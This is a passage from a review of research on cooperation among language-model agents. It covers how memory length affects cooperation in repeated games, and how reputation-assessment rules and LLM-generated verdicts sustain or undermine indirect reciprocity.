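With no history, most models defected more often than not, but one or two rounds of history usually raised cooperation sharply. This matches the experiment with students. With longer histories, cooperation often collapsed. Liu and colleagues call 18 of the 28 combinations "cursed" and the other ten "immune".

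The line between "cursed" and "immune" is a cooperation rate of 95% at every history length, which is a poor test of decline. Mistral 7B counts as cursed in the trust game because it never cooperated much, although its rate fell only from 37.8% with two rounds of history to 34.8% with 80. Qwen counts as immune in the same game, although its rate dipped below the line to 90.2% at ten rounds. Llama 4 Scout counts as immune in the traveler's dilemma, although it cooperated 0.4% of the time with one round of history, so the line evidently applies only from two rounds up.

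The main finding also holds under a stricter test. All 18 cursed combinations had lower cooperation with 80 rounds of history than with two, and in 15 of them the drop was more than 20 percentage points. The other three were all Mistral's. The decline was often uneven. In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 78.4% of the time with five rounds of history, 100% with ten and 66.6% with 20. Its three runs differed widely at both 20 and 40 rounds.

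The best-known figure in the study, GPT-OSS-20B's fall in cooperation from 92.1% to 20.6%, comes from the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which declines were rarest. Five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round of that game once they had any history. As in Pal and colleagues' all-cooperative games, this may show only that no agent defected first.

### Replacing the history

A longer history makes the prompt longer and also adds more past defections to it. To separate these two effects, Liu and colleagues kept the window in the trust game at 80 rounds but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The last column of the table gives the cooperation rate of agents that saw two real rounds and no invented ones.

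| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 real, 40 invented | 10 real, 70 invented | 2 real, 78 invented | 2 real only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5 | 10.6 | 46.0 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 13.5 | 26.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9 | 31.6 | 65.8 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2 | 11.6 | 70.8 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

A record of invented cooperation restored most of the lost cooperation in three models and some of it in GPT-OSS-20B. Mistral changed little, but its cooperation had declined little in the first place. This is the study's strongest evidence that the content of the record is what matters, because invented cooperation would not have helped if long prompts alone had caused the collapse.

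In the last two columns, all five models cooperated more with a long, mostly favourable record than with a short one. A long memory therefore strengthened whatever pattern it contained and did not harm cooperation as such, which the name "memory curse" obscures. Similarly, the students in Ma and colleagues' study became more dependable partners as their good records grew longer.

This may be because agents hold past defections against their partners, or because the model simply continues the pattern in its prompt, as language models tend to do. Liu and colleagues suggest that a prompt full of defections makes the model more likely to defect. At round 500, one GPT-OSS-20B agent with the long history gave no reasoning beyond copying out the previous round. The invented records cannot separate the two explanations. Both players always made the same move in them, so an agent that repeats its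 own earlier moves would act just like one that reciprocates its partner's. A record in which the agent always cooperated and the partner always defected would distinguish the explanations.

A second version of the test, in the traveler's dilemma, filled the old rounds with an invented mixture of full cooperation and full defection. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% when all the invented rounds were cooperative. Mistral's cooperation rate fell from 52.4% to 28.8%, while Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout stayed at 100%. An all-cooperative history therefore doesn't fully explain the two Llama models' high cooperation in this game, although their cooperation collapsed in the trust game.

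### Forgetting as forgiveness

Liu and colleagues also paired agents with different memories. In the trust game, an agent that saw two past rounds played against one that saw 80. When both agents were copies of Llama 4 Scout, the one with the short memory cooperated 32.3% of the time and its partner 4.2%. The agent with the short memory cooperated more in all five models tested. They conclude that a short memory works as a kind of forgiveness, while the agent with the long memory holds a grudge.

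The trust game is a bad setting for this comparison because the two players have different incentives. The agent with the short memory was always player 1, who prefers to invest if it expects player 2 to share. Player 2 earns more by defecting whatever player 1 does. Some of the gap could therefore come from the roles rather than from memory length, and swapping the memory lengths between the players would have shown how much.

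The public goods game gives more informative results because all players have the same role. When one agent with a short memory played with two that had long memories, it contributed in 37.7% of rounds in the GPT-OSS-20B group, compared with 5.0% for the other two. In the Mistral group, the figures were 70.6% and 48.8%. The gap was about five percentage points for Gemma, one for Llama 4 Scout and zero for Llama 3.3 70B, whose agents contributed in almost every round. Memory length therefore affected individual behaviour in some models, even among agents in the same game.

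Adding agents with long memories did not always reduce contributions. Groups of Llama 4 Scout agents contributed 82.6% of the time when all had short memories and 45.8% when all had long ones, but 88.7% and 90.1% in the two versions that mixed them. Averages for the all-long groups varied widely between runs, so the mixed groups' high rates may be due to chance.

The forgiving GPT-OSS-20B agent earned about a third of a point less per round than its partners. This is because all players receive the same share of the pool, so an agent that contributes falls one point behind each player that does not. An agent that sees only two rounds will also forgive a partner who defects on purpose but cooperates for two rounds between defections.

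Liu and colleagues describe forgetting as natural in people, and cite Ma and colleagues as evidence that too much memory leads people to hold grudges. This claim goes further than the experiment supports, because the longest record covered four meetings and cooperation still exceeded 50%. Forgetting can also damage cooperation. Stevens, Woike and colleagues (2018) simulated repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which players sometimes misremembered a partner's action, replacing it with a random one or one from an earlier encounter, and cooperation fell. Such errors can make a loyal partner look like a defector. A fixed memory window may affect cooperation differently, because it removes old rounds but keeps recent ones accurate.

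### Does written reasoning cause the decline?

Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse largely to agents reasoning less about the future. They counted words in the agents' written reasoning and found that forward-looking terms, such as "future" and "signal", made up a smaller share of the relevant vocabulary as histories grew. At 80 rounds, the share was 0.504 in immune combinations and 0.340 in cursed ones. Words about risk and betrayal hardly became more frequent, while words about cooperation became less frequent, falling by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B.

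This correlation arises partly because the forward-looking list includes phrases about maintaining or continuing cooperation, which an agent is likely to write when it is about to cooperate. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to change the reasoning directly. They took reasoning texts from the public goods game, had a Llama model grade them for forward-looking content, and used 1,751 of the highest-graded to train a small add-on to Mistral's weights. At a history length of 80, cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game. It also rose in the three games that supplied no training texts, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma.

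The training made Mistral cooperate, but it may not have done so by making its reasoning more forward-looking. The researchers did not select training texts by their final action, but 98% of the texts with the desired style ended in cooperation, so the model could have learned to cooperate regardless of the reasoning. The transfer to the traveler's dilemma is evidence that the model did not simply copy a label, because the cooperative move there is A3, whereas it was A0 in the training texts. The model could still have learned a general preference for the cooperative option. Training another copy on equally cooperative texts without the forward-looking style would help test this. Pairing the trained model with a partner who always defects would also show whether the training removed reciprocity along with the decline in cooperation.

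In another test, Liu and colleagues told agents to give their action without written reasoning. At 80 rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 100% of decisions in the trust game, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned. Qwen cooperated 85.2% of the time in the traveler's dilemma, compared with 8.0% when it reasoned. These are the most favourable cases, because the researchers picked the game with the largest difference for each model. Gemma showed the opposite pattern in the public goods game, contributing 53.0% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

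Cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points between memories of two and 80 rounds in 15 of the 28 combinations when agents reasoned in writing, and in eight when they did not. All eight involved Llama 4 Scout or one of the GPT-OSS models. Without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 96.8% to 25.3%. Written reasoning thus seems to make the decline more common, but the decline also occurs without it.

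Two details complicate the comparison. Without reasoning, all seven models cooperated in 87 to 100% of decisions in the prisoner's dilemma even when they had no history. They may therefore have stayed steady at longer lengths because they tend to cooperate whatever the record shows. The results at a history length of three are also odd. Gemma's contributions in the public goods game went from zero at two rounds to 79.2% at three and back to zero at five, and Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation in the trust game went from 100% to 60.9% and back to 100%. Both values at three rounds resemble those of agents that did reason, so some of these runs may have used the wrong prompt.

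### A hundred agents that can move

In a very different experiment, remembering even one round was enough to destroy cooperation. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a flat surface, where distance represents how close two agents are socially. In each of 500 steps, each agent chose whether to cooperate or defect and where to move. It then played a prisoner's dilemma with everyone within a certain radius, making the same choice against all of them. Agents scored 1 point for mutual cooperation, −1 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and −2 for cooperating with a defector, with closer neighbours counting for more.

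The prompt gave each agent scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness, and its last zero to three interactions with each neighbour. Hishiki and colleagues also ran a version without personalities. They averaged results over ten runs for the version with personalities and three for the version without.

| Remembered interactions | Cooperation rate, with personalities | Average neighbours | Cooperation rate, without personalities | Average neighbours |
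|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 17.6 | 0.962 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 3.8 | 0.834 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 2.7 | 0.750 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 2.5 | 0.509 | 7.1 |

When the agents had personalities but no memory, they formed a large, stable cluster of cooperators. With one remembered interaction, clusters repeatedly formed and broke up. With three, the agents scattered and almost all defected. Without personalities, cooperation also fell as memory grew, but agents with the longest memory still cooperated in about half of all decisions.

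Retaliation is unusually destructive under this world's rules. An agent that wants to punish one neighbour must defect against all of them, and each neighbour then has a defection on record. Accidental defections are also frequent, because the program flips an agent's chosen move with a probability of 3%. In a cluster where each agent has 18 neighbours and everyone means to cooperate, an agent that remembers one round has a 42% chance of seeing at least one accidental defection in its records. The chance rises to 81% for an agent that remembers three rounds.

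Hishiki and colleagues think that agents with less agreeable or more anxious personalities start the distrust, which memory then spreads. More agreeable agents cooperated more often (the correlation was 0.55 with one remembered interaction). But taking out the personalities removed both the differences between agents and a section of the prompt, and Ye and colleagues found that reformatting a persona could greatly change cooperation. Giving every agent the same average personality would separate these effects, because it would remove the differences but keep the section.

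They also measured the emotional tone of sentences about the past in the agents' explanations, on a scale from −1 to 1. The tone fell from 0.60 without memory to −0.24 when agents remembered three interactions. They interpret this as a cause of the decline in cooperation, since the tone was already more negative in the first 30 steps. However, each agent explained its decision after making it, so the explanation cannot have influenced that decision. Agents surrounded by defectors also have more bad experiences to report, and 30 steps may be enough for the populations to diverge.

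An earlier version of the paper included results from a second model, Gemma 3 4B. The revised version leaves those results out until the researchers validate them, so the published finding is based only on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Why agents without memory behaved so differently

Two experiments defined "zero memory" differently. In one, GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning and no history cooperated in 2.9% of decisions in the trust game and 47.4% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the other, Gemini agents without memory cooperated about 90% of the time on the surface.

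Liu and colleagues' agents had no information about what their partner had done. The Gemini agents had no record of past interactions, but they could see each neighbour's current move, which was also its latest. This gave them roughly the information needed to play tit-for-tat, even with agents they had never interacted with.

The agents could also walk away from their neighbours. An agent without neighbours earned nothing, which was better than the −1 for mutual defection or the −2 for cooperating with a defector. Cooperators could gather and leave defectors behind without remembering anyone. In Liu and colleagues' games, an agent had to keep playing the same partner and could avoid exploitation only by defecting.

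The timing of the reasoning may matter too. The Gemini agents decided first and explained afterwards, much like the agents that Liu and colleagues told not to reason, which also cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma without any history. The reasoning agents were also told in their prompt, somewhat misleadingly, that their partner would see their action in future rounds, even when the history length was zero. Many of them defected even though this gave them a reason to cooperate.

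The experiments differ just as much at a history length of one. Six of Liu and colleagues' seven models cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma decision, and the seventh in 99.1% of them, while cooperation in the Gemini population with personalities had already collapsed. There is no reason to expect one number of remembered rounds to be best for all models, games and group structures.

### What is known about newer models

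Neither experiment tested a current frontier model. The largest model Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-120B, is an open model well behind the strongest systems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old. In both experiments, every agent in a group ran on the same model, so the results provide little evidence about how different companies' agents interact.

The nearest evidence comes from Tewolde and colleagues, who tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are no longer the latest. Cooperation in their repeated prisoner's dilemma hardly changed with the number of past rounds the models could see, but the study covered only two, three and four rounds. Cooperation was equally steady over such short windows in most of Liu and colleagues' models, including several whose cooperation collapsed in other games when they could see 80 rounds. However,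 cooperation was higher with shorter windows when partners changed every round and agents relied on reputation.

Results for older models are also inconsistent. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2 settled into constant defection when given only the last ten rounds, but returned to full cooperation after about 50 rounds when given the whole game history. The number of rounds provided did not change how Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 behaved.

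In all these experiments, agents saw a verbatim log, whereas many deployed agents keep summaries. A summary might omit an old defection, making it easier for agents to resume cooperating. But if it keeps only a judgment of the other agent, as Kozobarich saw in the AI Village, it could prolong a conflict after all records of how the conflict began are gone.

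## Reputation, the rules for judging conduct, and when they sustain cooperation

The agents described so far mostly reacted to how a partner had treated them, which works only if the two meet again. An agent has no experience with a stranger, but other agents may, and it can use their judgments instead.

### What a reputation is

A reputation is an assessment of an agent, based on its past conduct, that others can use when they meet it. Most models allow only two values, good and bad. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* treats these values as a moral assessment of the individual.

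Suppose Player 3 helped Player 5 yesterday and refused to help Player 8 today. A log of these two actions is a raw record. It becomes a reputation when someone uses it to judge Player 3, for example as "bad", and two readers of the same log may judge differently. Player 8's memory of the refusal guides only Player 8 until Player 8 tells someone. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* similarly distinguishes direct reciprocity, which relies on individual memories, from indirect reciprocity, which relies on a group's collective memory.

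Trust is an attitude an agent has toward another agent it relies on. Player 5 may trust Player 3 because Player 3 has a good reputation, or because a contract protects Player 5 regardless of Player 3's reputation.

In some models, every agent watches the others and records its own judgment of each one. An agent then has a separate reputation with each observer, and these reputations can conflict.

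### Help from a third party

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, showed that natural selection can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the same two individuals never meet again. This is a form of indirect reciprocity, which they later summarised as "I help you and somebody else helps me" in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity* (2005).

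In their model, each individual has an image score, which rises by one point each time they help and falls by one each time they refuse. Others help only those with a positive score. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes how Wedekind and Milinski tested this with eight groups of ten Swiss students. A donor could pay 2 francs to give another student 4, and knew that this student could never return the favour. Before deciding, the donor saw every earlier choice the recipient had made as a donor. There was no score, so donors had to judge the record themselves. According to the review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, participants were more willing to help those who had helped others.

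### When a good reputation is worth its cost

An agent that helps a stranger gives something up now, and the return comes later from somebody else. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out when helping is worthwhile for a self-interested agent, then tested a gossip system for language-model agents.

They use the one-sided donation game, with cost c and benefit b. Agents are paired at random each round. Each donor becomes a recipient in the next round, and no two agents meet twice. For now, we assume that everyone sees every action. The discount factor γ is the weight of a point in the next round relative to a point now, so it plays the same role as the continuation probability δ did earlier.

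Suppose all agents help as long as nobody has ever defected. A donor who helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again in the round after that, and so on:

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − …

Each payment and the benefit that follows it form a pair worth γb − c at the time of the payment. The pairs are two rounds apart, so the total is

(γb − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses saves c, but nobody ever helps it again. It has no reason to help anyone either, so its total is 0. Helping is at least as good when γb − c ≥ 0, that is, when

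γ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. At γ = 0.8, a donor who helps can expect 1.4/0.36, or about 3.9 points, while a donor who refuses can expect 0. At γ = 0.3, helping is worth about −0.1 points, so the donor should refuse.

A public record lets strangers sustain cooperation at the same threshold as two partners who keep meeting each other, provided that everyone sees the record.

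Even a perfect public record can't sustain cooperation if the agents know which round is the last. A donor in that round gets nothing back for helping, so it has no reason to help. That removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the first round, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end.

Cooperation also fails if only the recipient sees what the donor did. In Zhu and colleagues' game, refusing to help has no consequences for the donor, because the recipient never meets the donor again and nobody else knows about the refusal. If the two could meet again, direct reciprocity would become possible. The proof also assumes that agents respond only to public information. Without that assumption, a disappointed recipient might stop helping others, and the resulting distrust could eventually reach the original defector.

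As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, universal defection remains an equilibrium, even with a public record and a high γ. If everyone else refuses to help regardless of the record, a donor who helps loses c and gains nothing.

Records are rarely complete. In the review *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (2012), Sigmund considers agents who know a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assume that it is good. A defector gets b from each agent who doesn't know its past, or (1 − q)b on average, while an agent that helps and is helped gets b − c. Helping therefore yields more when q > c/b. If the game continues with probability γ and an intended act of help fails with probability ε, the condition becomes qγb(1 − ε) > c. With b = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.03, agents must know at least 43% of their partners' reputations.

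An agent can lack information because it has never heard of its partner or because it missed the partner's latest action. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) treats these as separate forms of incomplete information.

### The problem of punishing a defector

The calculation above used a drastic punishment, in which a single defection ends cooperation for everybody, so one accident would be enough to cause a collapse. If a population makes 50 donations per round and each has a 1% chance of failing by accident, the chance of a collapse in the first round is about 40%.

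Zhu and colleagues use a milder punishment in the version of their game where recipients tell everyone what the donor did. Donors refuse only agents that someone has reported for defecting. A recipient's payoff does not depend on its report, so it has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Zhu and colleagues conclude that cooperation can again be stable when γ ≥ c/b.

However, their proof leaves out the case where a donor with a clean record meets a reported defector. Under the strategy, the donor should refuse to help. The defector then truthfully reports the refusal, and everyone refuses to help the donor from then on. If the donor helps instead, its record stays clean, which is worth about 3.9 points in the example above. A self-interested donor would therefore help, and if all donors do so, defectors go unpunished.

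*Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) describes the same dilemma for image scores. Refusing to help a defector damages one's own reputation, but helping defectors undermines cooperation. A community can avoid this dilemma by judging a refusal to help a defector differently from other refusals.

### Four assessment rules

An assessment rule specifies whether an action earns a good or a bad reputation. The literature often calls it a social norm. A first-order rule considers only what the donor did, while a second-order rule also considers the recipient's reputation. A second-order rule has to cover four situations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, write each rule as four verdicts, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, and concentrate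 on these four:

| Rule | Helps a good partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Refuses a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The simplified version of image scoring used here counts only the latest action. It is the only first-order rule of the four because its judgment of an action doesn't depend on whether the partner is good or bad. All four rules give the same judgments when the partner is good.

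Suppose Ann, who has a good reputation, refuses to help Bob, a known defector. Under simple standing and stern judging, Ann keeps her good reputation, and the next donor who meets her will help. Under image scoring, her reputation becomes bad. If the next donor, Carl, refuses to help her for that reason, his reputation becomes bad too, and the same may happen to anyone who refuses Carl. Each of them can recover by helping a good partner later, but until then others may refuse to help them.

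Under shunning, Ann also becomes bad for refusing Bob, but helping him would have had the same result, so she loses her good reputation just by meeting him. Bad reputations can therefore spread quickly, even if everyone intends to cooperate with good partners. Under stern judging, Ann stays good only if she refuses Bob. Simple standing is more lenient, and she stays good whether she helps him or refuses.

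Theoretical work supports rules that excuse justified refusals. Sigmund reports that Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested all 256 rules that may also take the donor's own reputation into account. Only eight, known as the leading eight, lead to stable cooperation when the whole population uses them. Under all eight, helping a good partner earns a good reputation, refusing to help one earns a bad reputation, and a good donor can refuse a bad partner without losing its good reputation. Simple standing and stern judging are among the eight, but image scoring is not. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* explains that, in later models, image scoring cannot stabilise cooperation when attempts to help sometimes fail.

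But image scoring needs less information. To apply simple standing to Ann, an observer must know that Bob was bad when she refused him, which a record of only how often she helped does not show. Sigmund notes that many people in experiments seem to use first-order assessments, perhaps because the others require more mental effort. He also points to eBay, where a simple average of customer ratings supported a remarkably high level of honesty, although it ignored the raters' own reputations. First-order assessment can also become more stable if it allows for isolated lapses, for instance by considering a partner's last two actions instead of one.

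### When observers disagree

The search for the leading eight assumed that all agents agree on each agent's reputation. This is realistic if they consult one shared database, but agents that keep separate memory files, as in the AI Village, can easily disagree.

Suppose everyone considers Dora good except Ann, who has misread a log entry. Ann refuses to help Dora, believing she is punishing a defector. The others see Ann refuse a good partner and judge her bad, so they refuse to help her. Under stern judging, the error also spreads through acts of help. When Carl helps Dora, Ann judges him bad for helping a defector, while everyone else considers him good. Under simple standing, Ann would still approve of Carl, because helping is always good. Under image scoring, Ann's reputation also suffers when she refuses, but nobody's judgment of her or Carl depends on what they think of Dora.

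Agents that disagree about who deserves help see one another's punishments as unprovoked defections and punish them in turn. Pires and Santos call this the punishment dilemma. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* similarly describes how wrongful punishment can lead to a cascade of bad reputations and eventually to defection.

Sigmund offers a rough calculation of the damage. Suppose all agents help only those they consider good, an intended act of help fails with probability ε, and h is the share of good verdicts on the agents' private lists. Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor in two situations. Either the donor helps someone the observer considers good, or the donor refuses someone the observer considers bad. If the two form their opinions of the recipient independently, h stays constant when

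(1 − ε)h × h + (1 − (1 − ε)h) × (1 − h) = h.

For any ε above zero, the only possible solution is h = 1/2. The verdicts are then no more informative than coin tosses.

Under simple standing, the observer approves of every act of help, so the first term becomes (1 − ε)h and the solution is h = 1/(1 + √ε), or about 91% when 1% of intended help fails. Under image scoring, the observer approves only of help, so h = (1 − ε)h. This requires h = 0, so everyone ends up with a bad reputation. The result for image scoring changes if some agents help unconditionally, because they keep their good reputations and others can recover theirs by helping them.

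Sigmund acknowledges that the assumption of independent opinions is false, but it is nearly correct if each agent sees only a few of the interactions. Stern judging also broke down after the slightest departure from perfect information in Uchida's simulations, which did not need this assumption.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight fail to evolve under these conditions and that the rest cannot sustain full cooperation. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* starts from this problem and, as its title suggests, offers finer scores than good and bad as a remedy. Finer scores could help because a single misjudged action would lower a reputation slightly instead of reversing it.

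Another remedy is to make people's opinions agree again. Pires and Santos added copies of an artificial agent to a simulated population of people with private opinions. The copies all share the same opinions and follow one fixed strategy. Under most assessment rules, a small share of interactions with these copies was enough to increase cooperation, because the simulated people could more easily distinguish cooperators from defectors. However, the simulated people judge the artificial agent only by its actions and ignore whom it helps, and no real people took part.

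### Which rules language models apply

If agents use a language model to decide who deserves a good reputation, the model's verdicts effectively become the assessment rule. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) measured these verdicts in 21 models. The study focused mainly on people who let such models influence how they judge others.

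Each prompt named a donor and a recipient and stated that the model had previously formed a good or bad opinion of the recipient. It then reported that the donor had helped or refused to help, and asked for a one-word verdict on the donor, "good" or "bad". The researchers combined five phrasings with 16 names and nine contexts, such as a request for money to buy food. This gave 43,200 prompts, or 10,800 for each of the four situations. The share of "good" answers in each situation gives a probabilistic version of the four verdicts. (For stern judging, the paper's methods section prints 1, 0, 0, 0, the code for shunning. This appears to be a misprint, because the description in words matches 1, 0, 0, 1.)

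The table shows the percentage of "good" verdicts for some of the models.

| Model | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 0.4 | 95.6 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 14.5 | 99.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 19.7 | 99.7 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100 | 2.5 | 83.8 | 68.4 |
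| Grok 2 | 100 | 0 | 72.3 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96.1 | 0 | 46.1 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 2.2 | 26.5 | 82.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 83.5 |

Almost all models judged it good to help good people and bad to refuse them. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which rated nearly everyone good. The models differed far more in how they judged conduct toward bad people. Phi-3.5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku came close to image scoring, so they would usually have judged Ann bad for refusing to help Bob. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging. Gemma 2 27B fell between image scoring and shunning, and Grok 2 followed no clear rule.

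In most model families, newer and larger models were closer to simple standing, while older and smaller ones were closer to image scoring. But a model's developer did not reliably predict its rule. The two Claude models differed by almost 50 percentage points in how often they excused a donor for refusing to help a bad person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also declined to judge many cases, especially those where the donor had refused to help, so its figures cover only the cases it judged.

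The verdicts also depended on details that the four-part rule leaves out. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted the average share of good verdicts by up to almost ten percentage points. For example, the models were more lenient when a woman refused to help a man than when a man refused to help a woman. The context mattered more. When the prompt described a concrete need and stated the costs and benefits, the models were almost 40% less likely to excuse the refusal of a bad person than when it mentioned only unspecified help. This may be reasonable, since refusing to buy someone food is more serious than refusing an unspecified favour, but differences based on names are harder to justify.

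Pires and colleagues' prompts do not quite test the rules from the theory. In the models of indirect reciprocity, a recipient is bad because of how it treated others who needed help, but the prompts do not include a reason why the recipient seemed bad. A language model that approves of feeding a hungry person regardless of what they have done will look like an image scorer, although it might judge a refusal differently if the refusal clearly punished the recipient for not helping others.

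### How much cooperation these rules would sustain

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 people who play the donation game and judge one another as a given language model would. Each person always helps, never helps, or helps only those with a good reputation, and people tend to copy strategies that earn more. The benefit to the recipient was five times the cost to the helper, and acts of help and assessments each went wrong 1% of the time.

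When everyone shared the same opinions, people helped in about 96% of interactions under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. The rules of most language models lay between image scoring and simple standing. When opinions were private, cooperation almost disappeared under every rule except those close to image scoring.

The best rule therefore depends on how information spreads. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, cooperation was higher than with any other model when opinions were public, but close to zero when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts led to moderate cooperation in both cases. If the trend towards simple standing continues, newer models may be better judges for communities with a central record and worse for those without one.

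Simple standing did much worse here than in Sigmund's calculation, where 91% of private verdicts remained good, probably because Sigmund's population contained only agents that help those they consider good, while Pires and colleagues also included agents that never help. When opinions differ, some observers will mistake a defector's refusals for justified punishment, which makes defection more profitable and encourages others to copy it.

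Small differences in how models judged behavior toward good people also had large effects on cooperation. GPT-4o's rule resembles simple standing, but the model excused about one in five refusals to help a good person, and its rule sustained little cooperation even when opinions were public. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged those who dealt with bad people in broadly similar ways, but Gemini excused 25% of refusals to help good people and Phi-4 only 3%, and the resulting levels of cooperation differed greatly.

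In these simulations, people all adopt the verdicts of a single model. Real people would sometimes ignore its advice or consult different models, which would bring back the disagreements that relying on one model avoids. The language models also did not decide whom to help, so the simulations do not show how they would act on the reputations they assign. All of these models are now several generations old.

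### Changing the verdicts with a prompt

Developers can try to change the rule a model uses to judge conduct by adding an instruction. Pires and colleagues tested four instructions on four models. One told the model that its verdict could influence whether others help, and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. This moved the models towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, approved of helping a bad person in 87% of cases, up from 62%, and excused refusing to help one in 44%, down from 70%.

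The models apparently treated "maximise cooperation" as an instruction to reward every cooperative act. In the simulation, however, image scoring sustained less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging when opinions were public. The instruction would therefore help mainly in communities where opinions are private.

Instructing the models to consider whether their verdicts clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged defection made all four less willing to excuse refusing to help a bad person. The other two instructions had less predictable effects. When told to imagine being in the donor's position, Phi-4 excused refusing to help a bad person in 84% of cases, up from 53%, while Qwen 2.5 7B became slightly stricter. When told to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B judged almost everyone bad. It approved of helping a good person in only 2% of cases,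 down from 85% without the instruction. A developer who wants a particular rule would probably do better to state the four verdicts than to describe the goal, although the experiment did not test this.

### Groups of three or more

In a group, a player may face good and bad partners at the same time, and a single action affects them all. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a three-player public goods game like the one in the memory experiments, but varied the factor R by which the game multiplies the pool. At R = 2, each point contributed returns two-thirds of a point to every player, including the contributor.

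An assessment rule now has to cover 12 situations, because the player can be good or bad, can contribute or refuse, and can face zero, one or two bad partners. A strategy has to cover six. Wei and colleagues checked all 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations of a rule and a strategy, with public reputations and occasional errors, to find those in which players cooperate and no rare newcomer with a different strategy can earn more.

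Wei and colleagues found 656 such combinations at R = 2. When they lowered R to 1.1, so that cooperation brought only a small gain, 128 remained. These share a principle they call "all good, help; one bad, halt". If both partners are good, contributing earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. If exactly one partner is bad, a good player should refuse, and refusing earns a good reputation. These requirements fix five of the 12 verdicts and leave the other seven free, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules. A search of four-player games led to the same principle.

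Defectors are rare in a cooperative population, so a defector will almost always be the only one in its group. If the other players contributed anyway, the defector would profit and its strategy could spread, which is why a single bad partner should stop cooperation. The verdicts for groups with two bad partners hardly matter because such groups almost never form.

Following the principle does not guarantee cooperation. Under 12 of the 128 combinations, the outcome depends on how many players have a good reputation at the start. Below a threshold, the population ends up with almost everyone having a bad reputation and nobody contributing. This happens under rules that make it hard for players to recover from a bad reputation, and when observers mistake good conduct for bad far more often than the reverse. Mistakes in a player's favour are then useful because they create the partners with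 good reputations that others need to restore their own. Wei and colleagues contrast this with two-player models, where a population always returns to the same share of good reputations.

Wei and colleagues also asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge actions in the three-player game, with 50 runs per situation and neutral labels for the two actions. Given only a basic description of the game, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of refusing, as in image scoring. The researchers then added either a summary of what the leading eight have in common or the goal of sustaining cooperation and deterring free riders. Both additions made the models approve more often of refusing when both partners were bad. But when exactly one partner was bad, the models approved of refusing only in a minority of cases.

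Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to be reliable judges. Under their assumptions, defectors could exploit a community that adopted these verdicts. But the models were asked whether an action was "acceptable", not what reputation it should earn to keep defectors from spreading. Refusing to contribute also harms the good partner, who loses as much as the bad one (two-thirds of a point at R = 2). In a two-player game, a donor who refuses a defector harms only the defector, so a judge could approve of punishment there but not in a group.

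## What happens when agents can see a stranger's record

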